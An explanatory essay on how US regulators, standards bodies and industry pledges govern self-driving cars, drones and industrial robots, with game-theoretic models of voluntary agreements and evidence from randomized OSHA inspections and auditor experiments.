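# Voluntary Coordination and Binding Rules for Autonomous Vehicles, Drones and Industrial Robots

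## The machines, the kinds of rule, and how a voluntary standard gains legal force

Autonomous vehicles, drones and industrial robots move near people while software does some or all of the steering. In the United States, three agencies oversee them, and each relies on a mixture of law, technical standards written by industry committees, and voluntary promises or disclosures by companies. A coordination-first approach lets industry agree on standards or pledges before, or instead of, binding rules. A binding rule is a legal requirement enforced by a penalty, a recall or the loss of a permit. The two can overlap, because a document that a committee wrote as voluntary advice may carry legal consequences by the time a company has to deal with it.

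### Three kinds of machine and their regulators

A self-driving car tracks its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, plans a path, and works the steering, brakes and accelerator. It can injure its passengers, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who did not choose to share the road with it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that those standards mostly assume a human driver and that NHTSA has finalized only one rule related to automated vehicle technologies. States control licensing and traffic law, and a separate federal agency supervises trucking companies.

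Which duties apply depends heavily on how much of the driving the software does. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels in a document called J3016. At Level 0 the human does everything. Level 1 adds help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 handles both while the human must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the human must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no human within its conditions, such as a mapped city in fair weather, and Level 5 has no such limits. Level 2 is driver assistance, while Levels 3 and up are automated driving systems (ADS). NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the agency's 2017 guidance, uses these levels and lets each company decide its own product's level. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026), a trade group, describes J3016 as adopted across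 the industry.

Drones carry parcels, spray crops, inspect power lines and survey disaster damage. A drone can fall on someone or collide with an aircraft carrying people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both dangers. Its main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, dates from 2016 and requires the pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in sight. Flight beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) needs an individual waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the rule kept responders' drones close to their operators in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024, when the drones could have followed long stretches of flooded highway.

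An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end, and it repeats a programmed task quickly and with force. It can strike a worker, crush a limb against a fixture or throw a part across the room. Most factories fence the arm off, so the people in danger are often those whose work takes them inside the fence. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for inspectors, describes a service worker who wiped a dirty sensor clean while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the path was clear, and the arm resumed its program and hit him. According to its *Robotics* page, OSHA has no standard written for robots. It applies its general rules instead, including those on machine guarding and "lockout/tagout", the duty to cut and lock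 off a machine's power before servicing it.

### From a pledge to type approval

The instruments that govern these machines differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them. Breaking a pledge has no legal consequences. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new US cars by 2022, and no regulator could have fined a company that failed to do so. A voluntary framework is more structured, since it sets out what a responsible firm ought to consider or publish, but it is no more enforceable. One example is NHTSA's 2017 guidance, in which the agency invited companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). A consensus standard is a technical specification agreed on by a committee at a standards body, such as UL 4600, which covers how to argue that an autonomous product is safe. A firm may ignore such a standard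 unless a law or a contract adopts it.

The lightest binding rule is a duty to report, such as NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to tell the agency about certain crashes. Self-certification goes further. A US carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and sells it without prior approval, and NHTSA checks afterwards, relying mainly on recalls for enforcement. Permits move the check earlier by requiring permission before the machine is used. In July 2020, 66 companies held California permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver aboard, and only two could test there without a safety driver (NHTSA, 2020). Type approval is the strictest, because an authority must approve the design before anyone may sell or use it. The FAA does this for airliners, where it is called type certification, and European countries do it for cars.

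Co-regulation combines binding rules with voluntary standards. The law sets the goal, a consensus standard supplies an accepted way to reach it, and the regulator keeps the power to reject the standard.

### How a committee's document acquires force

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) follows the British standards body in defining a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. Expert volunteers draft it in a working group. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the national standards bodies then vote and comment on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so "consensus" means the absence of sustained opposition rather than unanimity.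 Countries may then adopt the text as their own. The US robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012, is the national version of ISO 10218 (2011).

Revising standards is slow. According to OSHA, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) expects a standard's owners to revise or reaffirm it roughly every five years. Yet ISO finished revising ISO 10218 only in 2025, fourteen years after the previous edition.

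The committee's standards have no legal force of their own. The most direct way for them to gain it is adoption by reference, in which a regulator names the document in a rule and so makes compliance compulsory. NHTSA's lighting standard incorporates SAE specifications in this way. Such a reference fixes a particular edition, so a later, better edition is not binding until the agency amends its rule. SAE had for some years recommended a blue-green lamp to show other road users that an ADS is driving, but using it was voluntary. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed equipment specifications for ADS vehicles that include cyan lights.

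Accepting a standard as a means of compliance is less restrictive. The rule sets a required result, and the regulator announces that anyone who follows the standard has achieved it. A company with a different method can still seek acceptance for it. Winfield and Studley give the example of British wiring, where the law requires safe electrical work and following the standard BS 7671 is the most widely accepted way to show it. Drones in the US have a similar arrangement for Remote ID, the signal by which a drone broadcasts its identity and location. In 2022 the FAA accepted a method from the standards body ASTM, based on its specification F3411, as a way for makers to satisfy the Remote ID rule.

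Contracts can make a voluntary standard binding without a regulator. A factory that buys a robot line typically hires an integrator, the firm that joins the arm to its tools, conveyors and fences. OSHA's manual describes how employers write compliance with R15.06 into the integrator's statement of work and verify it when they accept the finished installation. An integrator that skips the standard is then in breach of contract, even if no law requires it to follow the standard. Insurers can also ask for conformity before they agree to cover a site or set the premium. The organization behind UL 4600 grew out of this kind of pressure, beginning in Chicago in 1894 as a testing laboratory backed by fire insurers.

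The last way a voluntary standard can gain legal force is through lawsuits over injuries. In a negligence case, an injured person can cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and the company can cite its own compliance. Neither is conclusive in an American court. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of their competitors had none, because an entire industry may be less careful than it should be.

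OSHA can make similar use of standards under the general duty clause of its founding statute, which requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. To win a citation, OSHA must show, among other things, that the hazard was "recognized" and that a feasible way of reducing it existed. A robot standard that has been in print for a decade helps to prove both. OSHA's manual therefore tells inspectors to evaluate robots against R15.06, even though the agency's robotics page warns that R15.06 and related standards "are NOT OSHA regulations". An employer that ignores R15.06 still risks a citation. But the standard has much less force than a rule, because OSHA must build the argument afresh in each case, usually after an injury or a complaint has prompted an inspection.

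### A worked example: Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108 is a nearly pure example of co-regulation. It would replace case-by-case waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) with a general rule. CSIS traces the proposal to 70 recommendations from a committee that the FAA convened in June 2021, whose members included representatives of Amazon Prime Air and the drone delivery firm Wing. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress then ordered the agency to write the rule.

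The first layer is a set of limits and goals in the rule itself. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main ones. Drones would generally stay below 400 feet, fly no faster than 87 knots and weigh at most 1,320 pounds including their load. They would need anti-collision lights and a "detect and avoid" system to keep clear of other aircraft. Requirements would tighten with the number of people below, from Category 1 (remote or empty land) to Category 5 (the downtown of a major city).

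Standards bodies would write specifications for the design, production and testing of drones, and the FAA would decide which to accept. A maker would test its drone against an accepted standard and file a Declaration of Compliance. The FAA would not examine each design as it does an airliner's, so the maker would vouch for its own product, as a carmaker does, but against a standard that industry drafted and the FAA accepted.

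The operator then applies for a permit or a certificate. A company that wants to deliver parcels with 80 drones, each under 55 pounds, over areas no denser than Category 3 would need only an operating permit, because the limit for package delivery under a permit is 100 active aircraft. If the fleet grew to 150, or the routes reached Category 4, the company would need an operating certificate, which brings a formal safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme, validation tests and closer oversight. In both cases the company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible for safety. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover the firms that supply the traffic data these flights depend on.

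Standards can settle how well a detect-and-avoid system must work, but not where the law requires one or for which aircraft, and the proposal is weak on this point. Many light aircraft carry no equipment that broadcasts their position. Drones would have to detect these aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, the crewed aircraft would in many circumstances have to give way to the drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). CSIS objects that population density measures the harm a falling drone could do to people below but is a poor guide to the chance of a collision in the air, since low-flying aircraft may be common over thinly settled land. The objection looks right, and a standards committee could not fix the problem, because makers do not have to demonstrate an ability that the rule does not require.

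The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, but the FAA did not publish one until 7 August 2025. An executive order called for the final rule by April 2026, and the statute required it by 7 December 2026. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on right of way and on position-broadcasting equipment. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House before publication, on 10 July and was still there on 8 December, the day after the statutory deadline. Until the rule takes effect, operators still depend on waivers.

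### Cars: from the guidance of 2017 to required competencies

The United States has no counterpart to Part 108 for self-driving cars. The 2017 guidance named 12 safety elements for developers to consider, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness, data recording and what the car does when something fails. NHTSA called the guidance "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". The agency kept its power to investigate defects and compel recalls, which covers an ADS like any other vehicle equipment, but that power works best after a fault has appeared on the road.

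In its 2020 notice, NHTSA explained that it had not set a federal safety standard because it thought it knew too little to decide what to measure or what minimum score to require. A premature standard might measure the wrong thing, hold back better designs and give the public a false sense of security. NHTSA proposed to concentrate on four functions: sensing the surroundings, perceiving what is there, planning a response and controlling the vehicle. It asked for comment on tools ranging from more guidance to new binding standards.

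The reasoning was sound for its time, but it relied on an expectation that wide deployment was still several years off, which no longer holds. By July 2026 Waymo, the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides, had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same article reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that an ADS must have, with objective tests so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. On 3 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a national strategy in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promising "the first safety standards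 for automated vehicle competency".

These remain plans. The strategy is guidance and creates no binding obligations, as Fischer explains to her law firm's clients in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026). In September, Lockridge reported in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) that NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, the step before a proposal, and was also updating its 2017 voluntary guidance. The new version should cover remote assistance, software updates and encounters with emergency crews. The agency has moved faster on removing obstacles. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive, and it has sought comment on interim guidance about exemptions for commercial deployment (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026).

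The industry's own standards do not set the minimum driving score that the competency tests would add. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when low sun blinds a camera. UL 4600 covers the written argument that the whole vehicle is safe. All three govern how a company analyses and documents risk.

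The table gives the US position in early December 2026.

| Sector and agency | Main consensus standards | Voluntary schemes | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (NHTSA) | SAE J3016 (levels); ISO 26262; ISO 21448; UL 4600 | Guidance of 2017, under revision; VSSA | Federal vehicle standards, by self-certification; defect and recall law; crash reporting under the Standing General Order; state permits in some states. No ADS competency standard yet |
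| Drones (FAA) | ASTM F3411 (Remote ID), used in an accepted means of compliance | Safety education campaigns; geofencing that makers fit by choice | Part 107, with waivers for BVLOS; Remote ID rule. Part 108 under White House review |
| Industrial robots (OSHA) | ISO 10218, adopted in the US as ANSI R15.06 | Cooperation between OSHA and the robot industry on safety information | General rules on machine guarding and lockout/tagout; general duty clause. No robot-specific standard |

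## What theory predicts about voluntary agreements and binding rules

In 2020 NHTSA said it knew too little to set a standard for self-driving cars, which is one example of a general argument for trying voluntary coordination before binding rules. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the opposite concern, that firms will sign a pledge and leave others to keep it. Both lines of thought predict when voluntary agreements should work, and the predictions are specific enough to test.

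### The case for letting industry go first

Rulemaking is slow, and technology changes in the meantime, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, gives the example of the federal safety standard for electric vehicles. NHTSA first asked for comment in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. By contrast, a developer of driving software can sometimes correct a fault within days of finding it.

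Firms also know more than their regulators. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, argues that people with front-line design experience work in industry and already sit on standards committees, which can revise a text faster than an agency can. Congress has taken a similar view since 1996, when it directed federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. The claim about speed is less convincing than the claim about knowledge, because ISO took fourteen years to revise its robot standard.

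Marchant's better argument is that no fixed test can include the situations nobody anticipated, which are where the danger lies. A federal vehicle standard must by law rest on objective, repeatable measurements, so a developer can design a car to pass them. This is a real problem for the competency tests that NHTSA now plans, though the driving test for humans has the same weakness and still keeps some bad drivers off the road.

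Early rules can also lock in a design. In 2022 American carmakers still could not replace side mirrors with cameras and screens, which European buyers had been able to get since 2016, because the US standard specified mirrors. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have invested in the technology and grown used to it, so it is hard to change. Advocates of waiting tend to quote the first half of the dilemma and leave out the second, which is an argument against waiting. A voluntary standard can also entrench a bad design once suppliers have built to it. The dilemma is therefore a reason to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, whether a committee or an agency makes them.

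None of this gives a firm a reason to follow the standard once it exists. Marchant concedes that makers of autonomous vehicles have little incentive to commit to private standards. He proposes that courts create one by treating conformity as a partial defence after a crash and non-conformity as partial evidence of negligence.

### A pledge among ten firms

A simple game shows why firms lack the incentive. Suppose ten robotaxi companies are considering a voluntary pledge to adopt a safety measure, such as an outside review of each software release. The measure costs each adopter 3. Each adoption also raises public trust in robotaxis, which is worth 1 to every firm, including the adopter. If all ten adopt, each gains 10, pays 3 and nets 7. A firm that drops out alone still gains 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a firm that leaves saves 3 and loses 1, so it is better off by 2. Firms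 therefore leave until none adopts the measure and each nets 0.

Now suppose that any defection brings, with probability p, a rule that costs each firm 6. A lone defector can expect 9 − 6p, so staying in the pledge is at least as good when 7 ≥ 9 − 6p, or p ≥ 1/3. A regulator can therefore hold the pledge together even if it would probably not act. The severity of the rule matters as much as its likelihood. If the rule cost each firm only 3, p would have to reach 2/3, and if it cost less than 2, a firm would gain by defecting even if the rule were certain to follow. An industry that successfully lobbies to soften a pending rule therefore weakens its own pledge.

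The threat of a rule is not enough to start a pledge. If no firm has adopted, each expects −6p. A firm that adopted alone would pay 3, gain 1 and face the same rule, leaving it with −2 − 6p. Universal defection is therefore stable at any value of p. Partial adoption is unstable because the defectors have already triggered the threat and each remaining adopter gains 2 by leaving. The industry therefore ends up with ten adopters or none. A trade association or an agency can help it reach ten by collecting signatures for a pledge that takes effect only when the tenth firm signs, so that a firm risks nothing by signing early.

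Regulators are often more lenient than this. Suppose the regulator tolerates one laggard and threatens a rule only after a second defection. The first firm to leave now gets 9 with no risk, so full adoption is not stable, however credible the threat. Nine adopters and one laggard is stable if p is still at least 1/3, because each adopter nets 6 and a second defector would expect 8 − 6p. In a real industry the firms would differ. The firm with the most to gain from being the laggard would be the one that found the safety measure most expensive, and its cars may well be the ones that most need it.

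Under a binding rule, the penalty can fall on the defector alone. If inspectors catch a defector with probability q and fine it f, a firm does at least as well by adopting whenever q × f is at least 2, regardless of what the other nine do. A fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough. Firms therefore cannot get stuck in a second, worse outcome, and they don't need a convener. But the agency must have chosen the right measure and be able to tell whether a firm has adopted it, and the pacing problem can make both difficult.

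### Where the threat comes from

Economists worked out most of this theory for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) begins with one firm facing a legislature that might act. The two sides can always find an agreement that benefits both, but the firm tends to remove less pollution under it when legislation is less likely. With several firms, free riding makes any agreement less likely.

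*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models a close parallel to the tolerated laggard. A regulator caps an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses the cap. The only stable group that meets the cap is the smallest one that still gains by doing so, and the remaining firms free-ride. In the two-firm example, one firm makes all the cuts and earns 84, while the other makes none and earns 100. Each would have earned 64 under the tax. All firms take part only if a single defection would make the deal unprofitable for the rest. Zero participation can also be stable, as in the ten-firm game.

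Their conclusion is fairly optimistic, because the participants cut enough to meet the cap for everyone and the only loss is efficiency. That result does not apply well to safety, because extra care at one robotaxi company may lower a city's total number of crashes but does nothing for the people near a rival's cars.

The regulator's threat is an assumption in these two models. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) derive it from citizens' ability to lobby for a law. Firms first decide how much to clean up. Citizens see the result and decide whether a law is worth the cost of organizing and lobbying. If organizing is very expensive, firms can ignore the citizens. If it is very cheap, satisfying the citizens would require so much cleanup that firms may prefer to risk a law. Firms act voluntarily when the cost is between those extremes. As evidence, Maxwell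 and his co-authors cite a 40% fall in US releases of seventeen unregulated toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

They also show that, under certain conditions, heading off a law in this way leaves both firms and citizens better off, since citizens could still have chosen to fight for the law. But they assume that the voluntary clean-up is irreversible and that citizens know what it will deliver. The first assumption fits a rebuilt chemical plant better than a testing routine that a software company can easily drop. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that cast doubt on the second. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.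 When every company signs up, they may therefore be making a real effort or doing just enough to avoid a law.

Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, that industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of regulation. American chemical makers did so through their Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster. US agencies, by contrast, tend to offer voluntary programmes when the threat has gone, as the Clinton administration did in 1993 after opponents defeated its proposed energy tax. Lyon adds that firms have more reason to fight a bill if they expect a favourable voluntary programme to follow its defeat.

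A single firm may have the opposite interest. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, volunteered to stop making them after new evidence appeared in 1988. It was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes, and its offer showed governments that a ban was feasible. The ban that followed hurt those rivals more than DuPont. By the same logic, a robotaxi company with a good safety record may want a binding rule. The public gains much more from a rule based on measured safety than from one that specifies the equipment the leader already uses.

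### Clubs, labels and cheats

A voluntary programme can also attract firms without a threat, if members get something that outsiders do not. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats such programmes as clubs whose benefit is a reputation that only members may claim. Customers, insurers and regulators usually cannot see how carefully a factory operates, so they rely on the programme's label. In the ten-firm game, a label worth at least 2 to each member would cover the net cost of adopting the safety measure.

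However, a firm can take the label without adopting the measure. Suppose that auditors catch a cheat with probability d and that the club then expels it. A firm does better by complying only if d times the value of the label is at least 2. If the label is worth 4, auditors must catch at least half the cheats. Without audits, no label is valuable enough to deter cheating, and a more valuable one attracts more cheats. Potoski and Prakash list three protections, which they call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessments look poorly protected by this standard.

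Even when nobody cheats, clubs face a second problem in deciding how strict to be. Strict requirements make the label more credible but reduce the number of firms willing to join, and if every firm joins, the label no longer distinguishes any of them. Joining can be expensive. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite initial costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for ISO 14001, a standard for managing a site's environmental effects. According to Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, the standard appeals most to firms with middling records, and less to the best or worst performers. If robot and vehicle makers behave the same way, a safety club will improve firms in the middle of the industry and miss those most likely to hurt someone. The organization behind a club may also quietly relax its requirements once the label has a good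 reputation, and outsiders especially suspect trade associations of doing this.

Club theory corrects one unrealistic assumption of the ten-firm game, that all firms are the same size. One company's accident can damage a whole industry's reputation, and the largest firms often have the most to lose. A dominant robotaxi operator might gain 4 from its own safety measure instead of 1, and would then adopt it whatever its rivals did. Voluntary effort by a market leader is therefore weak evidence that a pledge is working.

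### Responsive regulation

The threat in the ten-firm game is crude, because a single defection endangers all ten firms and the rule may take a decade to arrive. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose a ladder of responses. The regulator starts with persuasion. If a firm stops cooperating, the regulator moves up through warnings and penalties, and near the top it can take away the firm's licence. If the firm cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. They call this tit-for-tat strategy "provokable but forgiving", and argue that an agency with severe powers at the top will rarely have to use them. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, adds that the lesser sanctions are also crucial, because firms are unlikely to believe that an agency whose only penalty is drastic would impose it for a small offence.

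The threat of heavy penalties also changes with politics. Ayres and Braithwaite found that OSHA proposed four civil penalties above $100,000 under President Carter, none in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. OSHA's statute was the same throughout, so employers who judged the threat by the statute alone would have misjudged it badly.

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose enforced self-regulation, which partly answers the pacing problem. Each firm writes its own safety rules, the government approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. This uses the firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill for enforcement. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that the government set the required outcomes and license competing private regulators, and that every company be required to hire one. They work through the example of attacks on the AI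 models in commercial drones. They acknowledge the danger of collusion and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as one cautionary case.

An agency that cooperates with an industry can begin to defer to it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want public-interest groups to participate as a third party, with enough power to challenge both sides. In *Responsive Regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite says that money will capture and corrupt regulation without such third parties.

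### Capture of agencies and of committees

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971. He argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each firm but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so firms work harder to influence it. Stigler's followers often concluded that governments should regulate less.

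Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars have been too quick to allege regulatory capture. They would require a critic to show a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. Showing only that an industry profits from a rule is weak evidence of capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to OSHA's cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and he inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking. They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish a rule, because the public would be better off without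 the rule or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the rule's benefit to the public, but some remains.

Standards committees are harder to judge than agencies. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics use the goals in an agency's statute as a measure of the public interest, but a committee has no comparable mandate, and firms help write the standards they will follow. Marchant notes that academics, government staff and advocacy groups often take part too, but he reports the complaint that industry members predominate. Those members could weaken a standard to spare everyone expense, or keep newcomers out by requiring expensive procedures that incumbents already follow. Co-regulation helps because outsiders can compare the committee's standard with a goal written into law.

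### Predictions that evidence could refute

1. Pledges should succeed where outsiders can cheaply check performance and a credible rule is pending, and effort should slacken if the government drops the rule. A costly pledge that competing firms kept for years with no rule in prospect would count against the threat models.
2. Participation should stop at the level the regulator tolerates, and the missing firms should be those with the highest costs. A binding rule that follows a pledge should then change the laggards' behaviour much more than the leaders'.
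3. Programmes with outside audits and real sanctions should improve their members' conduct, while programmes without them should gain members and little else. If unaudited programmes do just as well, club theory has the mechanism wrong.
4. Early binding rules that prescribe a design should delay safer designs, and rules that set a required result should do so less. If firms under early rules innovate as quickly as firms elsewhere and injure fewer people, the case for waiting is weak.
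5. Committees dominated by established firms should write standards that those firms already meet, and committees on which insurers, unions or safety groups have real votes should ask for more. If membership makes no difference to the text, capture is a poor explanation for weak standards.

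## Experiments on inspections, auditors and industry safety programmes

The clearest way to compare pledges with binding rules would be to randomly assign companies to one or the other and count injuries. Probably nobody has done this with makers of self-driving cars, drones or robots, and there are too few robotaxi companies for a trial to show much. The best causal evidence comes from ordinary factories, warehouses and chemical plants.

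Most of this evidence concerns the effect of enforcing a rule rather than the effect of having one. In the American inspection studies, every workplace was subject to the same OSHA rules whether or not an inspector came, so the studies measure only the effect of an extra visit. They do not show how many more injuries would occur if OSHA repealed its machine-guarding rule. That number could be far larger than the number an inspection prevents or, if employers would fit guards anyway, close to zero.

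### Random inspections of American workplaces

California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar firms between 1996 and 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Sales, payroll, employment and firm survival did not detectably change. The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, so employers could not lower them just by telling inspectors less.

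The comparison was not quite random. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor notes that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to find matches by industry, region and size. Some of the matches may have been firms that the agency drew but its inspectors skipped. The Department rates the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

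Federal OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme later provided a better experiment. From 1999 to 2014 it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office could not visit its whole list, software picked a random subset. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep a worker off work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that each such injury costs society about $53,500, so an average inspection averted roughly $128,000 of harm. OSHA spent about $3,400 on each inspection, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work. That figure excludes employers' spending on repairs and fines.

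The foundation is more cautious about the size of the effect. In the researchers' pre-specified analysis of 13,251 workplaces, an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per visit, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably lower partly because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years, which made the two groups more alike, and the 4% figure does not correct for this. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, so inspections look worthwhile on the lower estimate too.

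Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found a less durable benefit in the same programme. OSHA gave priority to workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Using a sample of 61,702 workplaces, Li and Singleton compared those just above the cutoff with those just below, which should otherwise have been alike. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Inspections led to a drop of about 20% in the following calendar year's rate of injuries that resulted in days off, restricted duties or a transfer. They had no significant effect on the total injury rate, on the rate of injuries with days off, or on any measure in later years. The estimates are imprecise and apply only to workplaces near the cutoff, whose injury rates were far above average.

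A 20% fall that lasted one year would average 5% over four years, which is close to the result of the pre-specified analysis. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the benefit lasts. If Li and Singleton are right that it fades within a year or two, OSHA would have to return often, and it has too few inspectors to do so.

In a separate trial, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) divided 2,520 worksites into three groups: one received letters warning of high injury rates, one received the letters and inspections, and one received neither. They found no significant effects, but the results are largely inconclusive. With a second analysis added, they could rule out only reductions above 22% for letters and 40% for inspections, while earlier research had suggested reductions of about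 2% and 3%. Li and Singleton studied many more workplaces and also found no measurable effect of the letters.

*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) qualifies the finding about jobs. It compared plants that OSHA fined with similar plants that OSHA inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker increased employment by about 5% and were less likely to close. Plants with higher fines cut employment by about 1%, and their chance of closing rose by 70%. Watson's explanation is that low fines tend to go with hazards that are cheap, or even profitable, to fix, and high fines with expensive ones. A voluntary standard would spare plants the cost of fixing expensive hazards, but largely by leaving those hazards in place.

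### Threats and publicity

The models of voluntary agreements assume that firms respond to the threat of punishment. Johnson and colleagues looked for such a response among uninspected workplaces near the cutoffs. Those just above a cutoff had faced a much higher risk of inspection, yet their injuries did not fall relative to those just below. But OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so the result does not show how firms respond to a threat they know about.

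In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about most penalties above about $40,000, as some of its regions already did. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) summarizes a study by Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the inspection trials. He compared facilities near firms with penalties just above the threshold to facilities near firms with penalties just below it. After a press release, other facilities in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and one release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections.

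*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2022) also finds that worker injuries fell and that compliance improved up to 50 kilometres away. The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, but there was no improvement where unions were weak, probably because workers can use bad publicity as leverage only if they are organized enough. The study offers little support for voluntary disclosure, because each press release announced a penalty for breaking a binding rule after an inspector had found the violation, and the company had no say in what OSHA published.

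### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private firms to audit their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that stopped some plants from choosing and paying their auditors and rewarded the auditors for accurate reporting.

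Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution. The legal limit was the same for both groups, so better information alone made an existing rule more effective. However, because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the fee or the reward for accuracy mattered most.

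As in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, a robot maker or developer of driving software that wants a safety certificate can often approach several certifiers and hire the one it expects to be most lenient. This is a problem even if the certifiers are honest, because strict ones will lose business to lenient ones. Clark and Hadfield's proposal for competing private regulators has the same weakness, since each company would choose its own regulator.

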